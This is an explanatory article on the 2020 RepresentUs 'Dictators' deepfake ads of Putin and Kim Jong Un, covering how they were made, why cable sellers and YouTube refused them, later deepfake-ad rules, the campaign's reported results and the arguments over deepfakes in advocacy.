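# The RepresentUs Deepfake Ads of Putin and Kim Jong Un (2020)

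## The two ads: what they said and how they were made

On 29 September 2020, the day of the first debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the American anti-corruption group RepresentUs released two short video ads under the title "Dictators". In one, the Russian president Vladimir Putin appears to tell Americans that he does not need to interfere with their democracy because they are wrecking it themselves. In the other, the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un appears to deliver much the same message. The advertising agency Mischief @ No Fixed Address fabricated both speeches using actors and machine learning. RepresentUs had bought slots directly after the debate on Fox News, CNN and MSNBC in Washington, DC, but the ads were pulled shortly before airing and spread online instead.

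Both ads are deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio made or altered with machine learning so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The name comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who, according to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020), put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. "Dictators" used the same basic technique, the face swap, in which a model puts one person's face on footage of an actor. The technique had a poor reputation in 2020. A year earlier, the security company Deeptrace had counted 14,698 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic, according to Skinner's *French charity publishes deepfake of Trump saying 'AIDS is over'* (2019).

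Josh Silver and Joshua Graham Lynn founded RepresentUs in 2012. The group campaigns, mostly in cities and states, against political bribery, secret money and gerrymandering (drawing voting districts to favour one side). It calls itself "fiercely non-partisan". The ads were part of its "Save the Vote" campaign. In its press release, RepresentUs (2020) listed the campaign's four aims: that every American could vote safely, that officials would count all votes before anyone declared a winner, that the candidates would respect the result, and that the president would not use his power to intimidate voters, close polling places or stop the count.

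These worries were current that autumn. The pandemic had made voting in person a health risk, poll workers were scarce, and many states expected far more postal ballots than usual. Trump was saying, without citing evidence, that mail-in voting would bring massive fraud, and he had repeatedly refused to commit to a peaceful transfer of power if he lost, as Global News' report on the ads, *Too real?* (2020), noted.

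### The scripts

The deepfake Putin stands at a lectern bearing the Russian coat of arms and speaks English with a heavy accent. He brings up the accusation that he interferes in American democracy and replies, "I don't have to." He says that polling stations are closing and that Americans are divided and do not know whom to trust. He ends with the image of a puppet theatre, saying "There are strings we can pull" but that Americans are already pulling them for him.

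The fake Kim sits behind a heavy wooden desk. He calls democracy a "fragile thing", more so than his listeners care to believe. In the excerpts quoted in Thalen's *YouTube won't allow deepfake of Kim Jong Un discussing U.S. voter suppression*, his complaints are a little more specific than Putin's. He says that someone has manipulated the voting districts and that polling places are closing so that millions cannot vote. "If the election fails, there is no democracy," he warns. He ends with a smirk, telling Americans that for democracy to collapse, "All you have to do is nothing."

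A disclaimer follows each speech. In the Putin video, it appears at the 25-second mark, according to Lead Stories' *Putin Did NOT Address American People In English About Their Democracy* (2023). Viewers first read that democracy lives or dies with them and are directed to RepresentUs, then see the line "This footage is not real, but the threat is. Join us." Slightly different versions of this line circulate because the makers quoted it loosely in interviews. Critics immediately objected that the disclaimer came only at the end.

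The ads also linked to six steps that viewers could take before the election. These included registering to vote and requesting an absentee ballot (Weissbrot, *US networks drop deepfake democracy campaign at last minute*, 2020), as well as volunteering as a poll worker and pressing state officials to count every vote (The Hill, *Celebs share deepfake video of Kim Jong Un*, 2020).

### Why real dictators

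Lynn wanted an ad that would attract as much attention as "Back-to-School Essentials", a grim spot about school shootings for the charity Sandy Hook Promise. He approached Dini von Mueffling, whose public relations firm had worked on that campaign, and she put him in touch with its creators, who had since moved to Mischief. The fullest account of what followed is Watson's (2020) report in the trade magazine The Drum. Kevin Mulroy, one of Mischief's two executive creative directors, said they needed a way to talk about American politics without dividing the audience. His colleague Bianca Guimaraes said they looked for something all Americans agree on, and settled on wanting democracy. They then considered how the country looks from abroad, and who there would gain if its democracy failed.

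The agency first considered hiring actors to play invented dictators. It dropped the idea because real leaders with an interest in seeing the United States stumble would have more effect, Mulroy told Kahn (2020) in *These deepfake videos of Putin and Kim have gone viral*. The agency then thought of using deepfakes to make real leaders appear to read the script. Lynn also liked the plan because it would show the public what the technology could do, and he regarded the technology as a threat in itself.

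The team then went over the script word by word. Von Mueffling told Watson that viewers would stop listening if the dictators sounded too political, and that if the speeches were too inflated, they would turn into satire and nobody would believe them. Kim's part was harder to write because he rarely speaks in public and the writers had to imagine how he would address Americans.

The lines that the press quoted name no candidate or party, but some observers still saw a political tilt. The Western Journal's *Putin Video Released Day of Debate Was Actually Deepfake Video* (2020) called RepresentUs an "anti-Trump group" and quoted a passage from the group's website, which accused Trump of "laying the groundwork for an electoral coup" and described this as "beyond partisanship". The conservative site called this language "rabidly anti-Trump". Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher and a less hostile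 observer, told Thalen that the ads used figures whom Trump "has cozied up with".

Lynn told Kahn in an interview that RepresentUs had both Democrats and Republicans among its supporters and advisers. He acknowledged that the group strongly opposed Trump's attacks on mail-in voting and his encouragement of officials to close polling places, and he called what was happening "the ultimate expression of this degradation of the system".

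It seems fair to judge the ads separately from the campaign around them. A Republican could have agreed with nearly every line of the speeches. But the fourth aim of "Save the Vote" was a demand on President Trump, who was running for re-election, and the press release criticised him for refusing to promise a peaceful transfer. RepresentUs could answer that defending the count is not the same as backing Biden, which is right by its own definition of "nonpartisan". Still, few viewers who followed the link would have doubted which candidate worried the group.

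### Casting and shooting

Almost everything known about the production comes from the people who made the ads, through interviews, trade-press notices and an award entry. Their accounts differ only in minor ways.

The team began with casting and used a dummy script to keep the campaign secret. Around a dozen actors auditioned in what the agency called AI "makeup", with the leader's face laid over their own to see how well it fit. LBBOnline's *'Kim Jong-un' and 'Vladimir Putin' Star in Hard-Hitting Deepfake Campaign for RepresentUs* describes the overlay running live in the casting sessions. The director, Zach Math, said in shots' *Is deepfake the future?* that performance was the first priority, but that the team ran every shortlisted actor through the program to see who worked best physically.

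A face swap replaces only the face, roughly from the eyebrows to the chin. The hair, ears, neck and outline of the head are still the actor's, and if they don't match the leader's, the result looks like a stranger wearing a mask. So the team cast actors for their face shape, hairline and neckline, which Mulroy called "the hardest things to duplicate". The team also recreated the leaders' hairstyles and padded the actors' clothing to match the leaders' weight.

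Math noticed little difference between the shoot and any other live-action job, apart from the Covid precautions. Math filmed the actors against a green screen, behind foreground sets that imitated Kim's desk and Putin's podium, with lighting to match the backgrounds that would later replace the screen. The crew added tracking dots, small marks that let editing software follow movement from frame to frame so that anything added later stays in place.

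### How the face swap worked

The footage then went to deepfake artists at PlayTime Media, the production company. None of the makers' accounts names the program they used. A passage from MIT Technology Review's release-day report, reproduced on a St. Cloud State University blog, describes it only as an open-source algorithm. The common open-source programs of that period, such as DeepFaceLab, shared a basic design that helps explain how the ads were made.

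The artist begins with two piles of pictures, one of the actor and one of the target, here Putin. Software finds the face in each picture, crops it and turns it to a standard position. Training then involves three neural networks. The first is an encoder, *E*, which compresses any face crop into a fairly short list of numbers. The other two are decoders, which expand such a list back into a picture: *A* for the actor's face and *P* for Putin's. A picture *a* of the actor goes through *E* and then *A*, and a picture *p* of Putin goes through *E* and then *P*. The program measures how far each output is from the picture that went in, and adjusts the networks, over many thousands of rounds, to shrink the total reconstruction error:

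error = |*A*(*E*(*a*)) − *a*| + |*P*(*E*(*p*)) − *p*|, summed over all the pictures.

So far the program has only learned to copy. The trick is that both faces pass through the same encoder, and that its list of numbers is too short to hold a whole picture. The economical solution is for the list to record what varies in both piles in the same way, such as the angle of the head, the direction of the gaze, the shape of the mouth and the light. Whatever is constant in one man's face, such as the form of his nose or the texture of his skin, can sit in his own decoder. Once training is done, the artist takes each frame of the actor's performance, encodes it, and decodes it with the *wrong* decoder:

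new face = *P*(*E*(*a*)).

The output is Putin's face with the actor's expression at that instant, and the program blends it back into the frame. The method doesn't require matching pictures of the two men making the same face, so it works on public figures who will never pose for it.

Making a deepfake requires many varied pictures of the target. In its entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards (2021), Mischief said it compiled a "huge database" of images and video of the two leaders and ran the machine learning several times to get the best likeness. Mulroy used the word "bake" for running the footage through this process.

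Kim was the most difficult to fake. Guimaraes told Kahn that relatively little video of him exists. A decoder trained on few angles and expressions of Kim's face produces a blur or an average when the actor turns his head or forms a sound outside that range. Math added that the software "doesn't handle eyeglasses very well". A short code tends to lose details like the thin rims, which cover part of the eye region, and the reflections in the lenses, which change with every movement of the head.

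A face swap does not change the sound. According to Kahn, Mischief hired native Russian and Korean speakers to voice the lines. According to the Cannes entry, the on-screen actors were native speakers, so the same people may have provided both the voices and the bodies. Nobody involved mentions voice cloning, which would have been an unusual choice. Joe Wade, who had made a deepfake of the British prime minister Boris Johnson that year, said in the same shots article that high-quality voice replication existed but was not widely available.

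The last step was conventional visual effects. Mulroy said most people spot a standard deepfake right away, so the agency had a post-production crew clean up the flaws the algorithm had left in the swap. *Deepfakes aim to shake the election*, published by shots, credits Tantrum Studio with this work.

The makers said the work took ten days, but they measured different periods. Watson says the creative process took ten days from script to finished product, while in the Cannes entry, the ten days run from the shoot to delivery. In the MIT Technology Review passage, the team estimated that the equivalent in computer-generated imagery would probably have taken months.

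### Was it hard?

Guimaraes told Kahn that she came away somewhat reassured, because a completely believable fake was still harder to make than some technologists and national security experts had suggested. Math thought, in Weissbrot's paraphrase, that chillingly realistic deepfakes are surprisingly easy to produce with the right attention to detail, which he called "scary."

The two accounts are closer than they sound, because "attention to detail" here included special casting, sets and padding, repeated training runs and a finishing studio. Math himself listed the technical limits when *shots* asked him about them. A better-known case from a few months later also supports Guimaraes's view. The visual-effects artist Chris Ume made very convincing Tom Cruise videos with DeepFaceLab, an impersonator and standard editing tools. FlowingData's *DeepTomCruise breakdown* (2021) quotes him as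 saying that each clip took weeks and that "You can't do it by just pressing a button." A good face swap took a skilled crew in 2020, although a crude one was easy to make.

Making such an ad no longer requires an actor or a studio. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in 2025, generated realistic video from a text prompt, as Katie Couric Media's *How AI Videos Could Ruin Our Democracy* describes. The Diplomat's *Synthetic Sovereign* (2025) discusses voice cloning and generated video as ways to imitate Kim in particular. In 2026 one person with such tools can make a comparable clip in an afternoon, and the main obstacle is often a commercial service's rules on depicting public figures.

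### Was it the first?

RepresentUs and Mischief both promoted the ads as a first, but the wording of the claim shifted. Putterman (2023), in *That's not Vladimir Putin discussing US democracy; it's a deepfake*, quotes the press release as announcing the "first ever use of deepfake technology in a major ad campaign". According to MediaPost's *'Deepfake' Political Ads Banned At Last Minute*, the agency made the narrower claim to the trade press that this was the first deepfake with a political purpose in a major television campaign. By the time of the Cannes entry, the claim had become the first political use "with a positive agenda as part of an ad campaign".

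The RepresentUs ads were not the first to use deepfake technology. In April 2020 the insurer State Farm ran an ad during ESPN's premiere of the basketball documentary *The Last Dance*, in which 1998 footage of the anchor Kenny Mayne appeared to predict the documentary. Its makers used "a version of deepfake technology", according to Muse by Clios' *Kenny Mayne Predicted 'The Last Dance' 22 Years Ago* (2020). In August the streaming service Hulu put the faces of three sports stars on body doubles.

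Political examples go back further. In 2018 the Belgian social-democratic party sp.a published a fake video of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement, to promote a petition for stronger climate policy. The party's political director told Poynter (2018) that the idea was "to use a bad guy to promote a good cause", a description that also fits "Dictators". Whether the video counts as a deepfake is debatable, since the party's head of social media made it in a few hours with the effects program After Effects. The French charity Solidarité Sida provides a stronger example of a political deepfake with a positive agenda in an ad campaign. In October 2019, a year before Mischief's ads, it released a deepfake of Trump announcing the end of AIDS. The release came three days before a donor conference for the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.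 The video was part of a months-long campaign that included posters and a festival. According to *Introducing "Treatment4All"* by Focus 2030, an organisation that supported the campaign, the video drew 8 million views in three days.

Two more came in the first half of 2020. Shortly before the Delhi election that February, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) circulated videos in which Manoj Tiwari, its leader in the city, appeared to speak English and Haryanvi, a dialect spoken by many voters he wanted to reach. The Quint's *Manoj Tiwari Used Deepfake to Reach Larger Voter Base* reports that the makers used a lip-sync algorithm, which changes only the mouth to match a new soundtrack. A party official said that the videos went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. According to ThePrint, he later described them as a pilot that the party had not used in any actual campaign,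 which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that they went to 5,800 groups.

Then on 14 April the climate group Extinction Rebellion Belgium released a video in which the prime minister, Sophie Wilmès, appears to blame the pandemic on ecological destruction and hand the recovery plan to a citizens' assembly. The group called it a "fictional video speech" in its announcement, *Extinction Rebellion starts new series of actions* (2020). The Brussels Times' *XR Belgium posts deepfake of Belgian premier linking Covid-19 with climate crisis* (2020) called it a deepfake and said it was made by altering a recording of an earlier address by Wilmès. Here too, campaigners made a national leader appear to deliver their message without her consent.

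None of these earlier political videos was a paid spot on American television. The agency's narrow claim to the trade press is therefore the best supported, but it depends on a broadcast that never took place.

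## Who refused the ads, and how they spread without airtime

The broadcast was cancelled about a day before the debate. Nobody on the television side has publicly explained why, and reporters disagreed about who made the decision.

### The cable refusals

RepresentUs blamed Fox News, CNN and MSNBC in Washington for keeping the ads off the air. Its press release called the ads "so bold" that the stations had pulled them "without a rationale". If the stations gave no reason, the group was only guessing that the ads' boldness was the cause. The agency told MediaPost that the spots had already been approved. Lynn told Kahn that the group had repeatedly asked for an explanation, and a week after the debate Mulroy told Watson that it still hadn't received one.

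Kahn wrote that "all three networks" refused the ads. MediaPost attributed the decision to the networks' local affiliates, which is odd because affiliates are normally local stations that carry a broadcast network's programmes, and CNN and MSNBC are cable channels. Weissbrot reported that local cable operators pulled the ads after "local stations' legal teams" rejected them. The only known comment from any of the three channels came from a Fox News spokesperson, who told The Hill that RepresentUs had never approached the channel's national operation. CNN and MSNBC did not immediately respond.

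Fox's answer makes sense given how local cable ads are sold. A national cable channel sells most of its own advertising but leaves a few minutes an hour to cable operators, which sell that time for their own areas, either directly or through a firm that represents several operators. An advertiser who wants to reach only Washington buys from the operator or firm, whose staff review the ad, and the channel's national sales department may never see it.

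The cable company Comcast has decided similar disputes over other ads. In 2018, a lawyer for a candidate for county executive in the Washington suburbs asked Comcast Spotlight, the company's advertising sales division, to take down an attack ad. Comcast left the ad up, according to Maryland Reporter's *In MoCo exec race, Comcast refuses Blair request* (2018). The Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group, said Comcast rejected its ad attacking Rupert Murdoch and Fox News because the ad didn't meet Comcast's guidelines, The Blaze reported.

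So Weissbrot's version is the most plausible, and people who say "the networks banned it" are probably blaming the wrong party. Weissbrot's version would also explain why three rival channels dropped the same ads at the same time, since one local seller could have controlled the slots on all of them. This is still an inference, because no operator has publicly said it rejected the ads. Federal law requires cable operators to log requests to buy time for ads on national political issues, including whether they accepted or rejected each one, and to keep the log for at least two years. Such an entry could have shown who refused the ads, but none of the press reports cites one.

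The remaining discrepancies are smaller. Weissbrot and Watson dated the refusal to Monday, 28 September, while Thalen put it on Tuesday, the day of the debate. Monday is more likely, though Weissbrot and Watson both relied on the agency. The press release and most of the coverage limit the purchase to the Washington area, but the agency's Cannes Lions entry the following year described a local purchase "in a number of states". The agency may have been loosely describing the same purchase, since the Washington television market extends into Maryland and Virginia, but the wording also made the campaign sound bigger to the jury.

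### Why an operator could say no

American law treats a candidate's ad differently from an issue ad, which is a political ad from a group other than a candidate's campaign. Under Section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that sells time to one candidate must offer equal opportunities to the candidate's rivals and may not censor what any of them say. The ban on censorship also binds local cable companies, according to Broadcast Law Blog, a site for the broadcasting industry. Because stations and cable companies cannot refuse a candidate's ad over its content, the law shields them if the ad defames someone.

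Neither the ban nor the shield covers ads from outside groups, according to *AI in Political Advertising*, a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright. The Supreme Court upheld broadcasters' right to refuse such ads in *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973). A group of businessmen opposed to the Vietnam War had tried to buy one-minute spots on a Washington radio station, which refused because it had a policy against selling time for views on controversial issues. The Democratic National Committee separately asked for a ruling that broadcasters could not have such a policy. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that neither the Communications Act nor the First Amendment requires broadcasters to accept paid editorial ads. The majority feared that a right to buy time would favour the rich and draw the government into supervising what stations aired.

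RepresentUs was in much the same position as the businessmen. Its ads didn't promote a candidate's campaign, so the seller could refuse them without giving a reason.

Because sellers are free to refuse issue ads, they can be liable for the ones they accept, which makes them cautious. In the 2018 dispute, the candidate's lawyer wrote to Comcast that it had "full power to reject" the ad "for any reason" and would be responsible for any defamation. In the spring of 2020, Trump's campaign sued a station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, over an issue ad that used an edited speech to claim he had called Covid a hoax. The court dismissed the case. Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, later sued stations over an ad that cut a CNN interview so that he seemed to call all Republicans racist. Both ads used ordinary editing. Broadcast Law Blog points out that a station has to pay to defend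 such a suit even if it wins.

Defamation alone is a weak explanation for refusing "Dictators", since Putin and Kim seem unlikely to sue a Washington cable operator over a speech that ends with a disclosure that it is fake. The lawyers may have worried more about showing viewers a fake head of state minutes after a presidential debate, and Henry Ajder told Thalen that refusing "perhaps was the right call" for an audience unfamiliar with deepfakes. Lynn also wondered whether the ads needed more of a disclaimer, or one at the start. He told Watson he was looking for other places to run them on television, but no report shows that he found one.

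### YouTube and Facebook

YouTube's refusal is much better documented. Google, which owns YouTube, confirmed to The Hill that it had refused to run the videos as paid ads. Google spokesperson Charlotte Smith said the company's policies prohibit ads "fundamentally edited to distort reality (like deepfakes, or photoshopped images)".

Smith described a ban on a technique, but the written rule was narrower. In a notice to advertisers, Google (2019) had clarified that its misrepresentation policy extended to "manipulating media to deceive, defraud, or mislead others". RepresentUs could have argued that an ad with a disclaimer deceives nobody. Google could reasonably have replied that viewers can skip many YouTube ads after five seconds, long before the disclaimer appears.

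The refusal did not affect organic posts, which users upload and share for free. Both videos stayed on YouTube, which became their main platform. The company would not run them as paid ads, but anyone could look them up or share them.

Kahn wrote that Facebook had said it would ban any video made with deepfake technology, "regardless of their content". The rule Facebook announced in January 2020, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020), was narrower and applied only to videos that met two conditions. The editing had to be not apparent to an average person and likely to mislead someone into thinking the subject had said words they did not say. The video also had to be a product of AI that merged, replaced or superimposed content so that it appeared authentic. Parody and satire were exempt.

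"Dictators" clearly met the second condition. The first is debatable, since a viewer who watched to the end would learn the truth but one who stopped early might not. The makers had tried to avoid satire, and the ads were not obviously satirical. Facebook seems to have left them alone. The agency listed Instagram, which Facebook owned, among the places where RepresentUs shared the videos, and no report mentions a removal. The agency also wrote that "most channels blocked paid given the deepfake", but it did not name them, and YouTube is the only platform that has confirmed such a refusal.

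### The same ads under the rules of 2026

A group that tried to buy the same cable slots in late 2026 would still have no right to them, and no federal rule would require a label. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, came closest to creating such a rule. In July 2024 it proposed requiring an on-air disclosure for political ads containing AI-generated content, but the proposal never became a rule. It covered issue ads as well as candidates' ads, so it would probably have applied to "Dictators". The commissioners approved the proposal 3–2 on party lines without saying when a final rule might follow, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). Carr (2024), one of the two opponents, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* that the agency was echoing a Democratic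 Party initiative just before an election. Carr has since become chairman, and in March 2026 he celebrated the removal of more than 1,200 provisions from the FCC's rulebook (Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*).

The large platforms now ask political advertisers to disclose synthetic content. Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) introduced this requirement for verified election advertisers whose ads inauthentically depict real people, and Google reminded them in *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) to keep ticking the relevant box. But the requirement applies to election ads, which Google's *Update to policy on election advertising in the United States (November 2019)* (2019) defines as ads that feature an officeholder, a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Ads that show two foreign dictators talking about polling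 places may not meet that definition.

The rule that Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in November 2023 is broader, covering ads about social issues as well as elections. It requires disclosure when a realistic video shows a real person saying something they did not say, as "Dictators" does. Facebook and Instagram still had disclosure rules for political ads in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

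Most of the new law is at state level. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 30 states with protections in May 2026 (*30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*). Many of these laws protect candidates, so they would not cover a fake Putin. Tennessee's law, which is typical, requires a disclosure when a deepfake depicts a candidate. The law came up in July 2026, when an outside group ran an ad with an AI-generated version of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor. Her lawyer threatened to sue the group, and her campaign said that the cable ad sellers Comcast and Viamedia had already removed the ad (Axios, *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad*, 2026).

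A few states wrote broader laws. Hawaii restricted deceptive ads depicting any "individual" if the distributor recklessly disregarded the risk of changing how people voted. The law could have covered "Dictators", which was meant to change whether people voted. But a federal judge struck it down in January 2026 in a case brought by the satirical site the Babylon Bee, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported.

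The laws of the states bordering Washington matter more here, because ads bought in that market can reach suburban viewers in Maryland and Virginia. Maryland's law took effect on 1 June 2026 and defines a deepfake as a realistic false depiction of "a person", which includes foreign leaders. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), an offence also requires materially false information, an intent to influence voters or misstate facts about voting, and actual or intended harm to a voter or petition. RepresentUs did want to influence people's decision to vote, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove the other elements. The speeches' complaints about closed polling places and manipulated districts were ordinary political claims, and encouraging someone to vote hardly harms them. The law also exempts a cable operator that was paid to carry a deepfake if it made a good-faith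 effort to establish that the ad was not deceptive, though an operator short of time might find it easier to refuse the ad.

Virginia has no comparable rule. A bill there originally required disclosure on AI political ads, but a House committee turned it into a fast-track defamation procedure (Kutner, 2026, *Virginia effort to force disclosure on AI political ads*). It died in conference five days later (BillTrack50, 2026). Wiley Rein does list Virginia among the states that let people sue over unauthorised AI imitations of themselves. In theory a foreign leader might use such a law, but he would have to sue in an American court.

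### Turning the ban into publicity

Without television airtime, the campaign depended on people sharing the videos. In its press release, the campaign promised help from Katy Perry, Orlando Bloom, Amy Schumer and other celebrities. The agency's Cannes entry later listed nine people who had shared the ads, including Schumer, Sia, Michael Douglas and Monica Lewinsky. Schumer is the only name on both lists. She and the film director Adam McKay posted the same three sentences, which suggests that the campaign supplied the text.

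The refusal became the news. In the Cannes entry, the agency wrote that it had reworked the story "to this new banning angle, which ultimately helped the campaign go viral". The change is visible in two versions of the press release from the same day. RepresentUs said on its own website that the stations had "pulled" the ads, but used the word "banned" in the version it sent out through a newswire. Many headlines then repeated some form of "banned". The people who supplied most of the facts about the refusal had a reason to make it sound dramatic, though this doesn't mean it was a stunt.

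The campaign's makers have given inconsistent accounts of whether they paid for any of the attention. "Everything was organic," the agency wrote in the Cannes entry. In its 2021 entry for The One Show, an American advertising award, it said it had "doubled-down on paid social" after losing the television slots. In the entry reproduced in The One Show's *Dictators* (2022), the phrase is "organic social". The marketing database WARC lists the budget only as "up to 500k" and the medium as online video.

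### The reported results

The most impressive-sounding figure is for earned media, the press coverage and sharing that a campaign did not pay for. The agency gave it as 1.2 billion in one part of the Cannes entry and 1.4 billion in another, without explaining the difference or stating a unit. The unit is most likely exposures, an estimate that adds up the audiences of every outlet and account that mentioned the ads, whether or not anyone in those audiences noticed. It cannot be dollars, because the agency valued the same coverage at $2.6 million. At 1.4 billion, there would be more than four exposures for every person in the United States. A week after the launch, Watson reported hundreds of thousands of views.

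Accounts of the website's traffic also differ. Kahn wrote on 2 October that RepresentUs's site had just had its two busiest days ever. Four days later, Lynn told Watson that the three days after the launch were the busiest of the year. The agency's Cannes entry claimed the "second-highest traffic day of the year to election day", which could mean second only to election day or second among the days before it. All three claims may describe the same spike, though only Kahn's describes an all-time record.

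The agency also reported 250% more website traffic, 150% more email sign-ups and 3,000% more mentions of the hashtag #SaveTheVote, but gave no starting numbers or time periods for any of them. The hashtag figure is the least informative, since the hashtag was the campaign's own slogan and may have had very few mentions to begin with. The agency called the email sign-ups "a clear indicator of behavior change". They come closest to measuring something people did, but they show only that more people joined a mailing list. Lynn told Watson that the next job was to get more of the visitors to act.

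None of the figures measures votes or changed attitudes. Nobody has reported comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who did not, which would be necessary to find out whether the ads brought anyone to the polls. The audience is also uncertain, because online views came from around the world and the Putin clip kept circulating long after the election, including in 2023 reposts that PolitiFact corrected. Greg Hahn, Mischief's co-founder, offered Weissbrot a looser test: "If we have a democracy in two months, we know it worked."

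Advertising juries recognized the campaign but did not give it their top prizes. It made three shortlists at the British D&AD awards, two for low-budget work, according to D&AD's *Dictators* (2021). In 2021, the One Show listed it in three categories, including visual effects, and gave it a Merit, the level below its Pencils, for its use of social channels. The One Show gave it another Merit in 2022, for creative effectiveness.

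## Arguments for and against deepfakes in advocacy

The makers defended "Dictators" by arguing that a fake dictator would attract attention in a crowded election, that the ads would show the public what deepfakes can do, and that a deepfake disclosed as fake deceives nobody. Each argument has some merit, but the first two depend on viewers being fooled for a while, which conflicts with the third.

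### Attention

In the press release, Lynn said that leaders with a stake in the collapse of American democracy would bring viewers "face-to-face" with its fragility. Math told shots that politics was full of false information meant to keep people from voting, and that he hoped an obvious deepfake would cut through it.

The harshest reply was The Next Web's *Who thought political ads featuring Deepfake Putin and Kim trashing the US* (2020), published on the day of the release. Its writer thought that voters already faced more bots, tricks and propaganda than they could handle, and that the ads were "just more signal distortion" with no new information. The writer could not imagine anyone who would vote only after hearing a fake Putin.

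That last complaint sets too high a standard for an ad. Most campaigns to raise turnout tell people things they already know, and this one at least linked to practical steps. The complaint about noise is stronger. The ads got attention, but much of it went to the deepfakes and the refusal to air them. For example, The Next Web's own article discusses deepfakes at length but never mentions the closed polling places that both dictators talk about.

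### Teaching the public about deepfakes

Josh Silver, RepresentUs's other co-founder, called deepfakes a new kind of threat to democracy and said in the press release, "This ad exposes the threat for all to see." The release also pointed readers to a page on the dangers of deepfakes. Math made a similar argument, saying that the medium was part of the message.

A viewer who believed in the fake Putin for 25 seconds and then read the disclaimer would have learned that such fakes exist, but not how to spot the next one, because neither speech mentions deepfakes and the disclaimer gives no advice. Such advice seems to matter. In *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, Huang and Hu (2025) tested several kinds of lesson on American residents in a two-wave online experiment and found that tips on technique made people better at detecting deepfakes.

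Teaching people that video can be faked may also do harm. In 2018 BuzzFeed released a deepfake of Barack Obama that, like Silver's, was meant to educate. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people three cuts of it in an experiment that Chadwick (2020) introduces in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*. The videos were more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, but the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Politicians can exploit such doubt. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, described the "liar's dividend" in KPAX's *Viral celebrity deepfake ad warns of AI*: once the public knows about deepfakes, people can credibly dismiss real footage as fake. In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that a genuine video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake.

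Two short ads can't have added much to doubt that was already spreading, and keeping the public ignorant would hardly have been better. But Silver's defence would suit an ad about deepfakes better than these ads, which were about voting.

### Whether disclosure is enough

"The video was faked, but the message is real," RepresentUs said in a statement quoted by Thalen. Henry Ajder, who sympathized with the decision to pull the ads, told Thalen that the campaign was clearly meant to be controversial but obviously not meant to deceive.

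Ajder's two opinions are compatible, since an honest purpose doesn't guarantee that the audience will understand. Unlike people who click on a video titled as a deepfake, people who leave the television on after a debate don't know they are about to see one, and some will have left the room before the disclaimer appears.

The Next Web's writer wanted the disclaimer on screen throughout, arguing that the makers could not control what others did with the clips but should not have made abuse "ridiculously easy". The reposts of 2023 showed that this was good advice. Research also supports an early label. Lu and Yuan (2024), in *I know it's a deepfake*, found that a disclaimer placed before a deepfake parody affected whether viewers recognised it as one.

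The disclaimer probably came last because a label from the first frame would have spoiled the surprise, and with it the shock and the demonstration, though none of the makers has explained the choice in detail. Math called the campaign an "obvious deepfake", yet the agency had paid a studio to remove the flaws that would have made it obvious, and von Mueffling had worried that satire would leave nobody believing the speeches. By contrast, Joe Wade, who made the Boris Johnson deepfake, told shots that his team had made sure viewers would see at once that its videos were satirical. "Dictators" was built to deceive viewers briefly, though it deceives nobody who watches to the end.

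### Did foreign powers need to interfere?

The Next Web's most serious objection was to the ads' message. It read the fake leaders as denying that they were meddling in American democracy, when there was "ample evidence" that the real ones were. On that reading, an ad that tells Americans to look only at themselves would help Moscow.

In the script, the fake Putin says only that he does not *have* to interfere, which leaves open whether he does. But the line is a reply to an accusation ("you blame me"), and a viewer could easily hear it as a denial.

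The best evidence on what foreign governments did in 2020 is the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a declassified assessment by the American intelligence agencies. It distinguishes "election influence" from "election interference", which people often conflate. Influence covers any effort by a foreign government to affect an election, including its candidates, its voters and their preferences. Interference is the part of influence aimed at the technical side of an election: registering voters, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results.

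The agencies had no indications that any foreign actor had tried to alter the technical side of the 2020 election. They also judged, with high confidence, that Putin had authorised influence operations meant to damage Biden and the Democrats, support Trump, weaken confidence in the election and deepen social divisions. Andriy Derkach, a Ukrainian legislator with ties to Russian intelligence, released audio recordings four times to implicate Biden in corruption. A Russian troll farm set up short-lived branches in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria, where local staff did not know who they were working for. Other online accounts disparaged postal ballots and sometimes tried to persuade left-leaning Americans that neither candidate was worth a vote.

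The claim that "they do not interfere" is false of Russia in the everyday sense of "interfere" and true only in the agencies' narrow sense. The assessment discusses Russia, Iran, China, Hezbollah, Cuba and Venezuela but does not mention North Korea, so it does not support The Next Web's claim of "ample evidence" about Kim.

The claim "They do not need to" is much harder to test, because the agencies did not assess whether foreign efforts affected the outcome, and they do not study American politics or public opinion. Somebody in Moscow evidently thought the Russian operations were worth paying for, but some of the agencies' findings fit the fake Putin's image of Americans pulling the strings for him. Russian operators amplified existing domestic quarrels, repeated Trump's own messages about the results, and passed allegations to American officials and media figures who spread them further.

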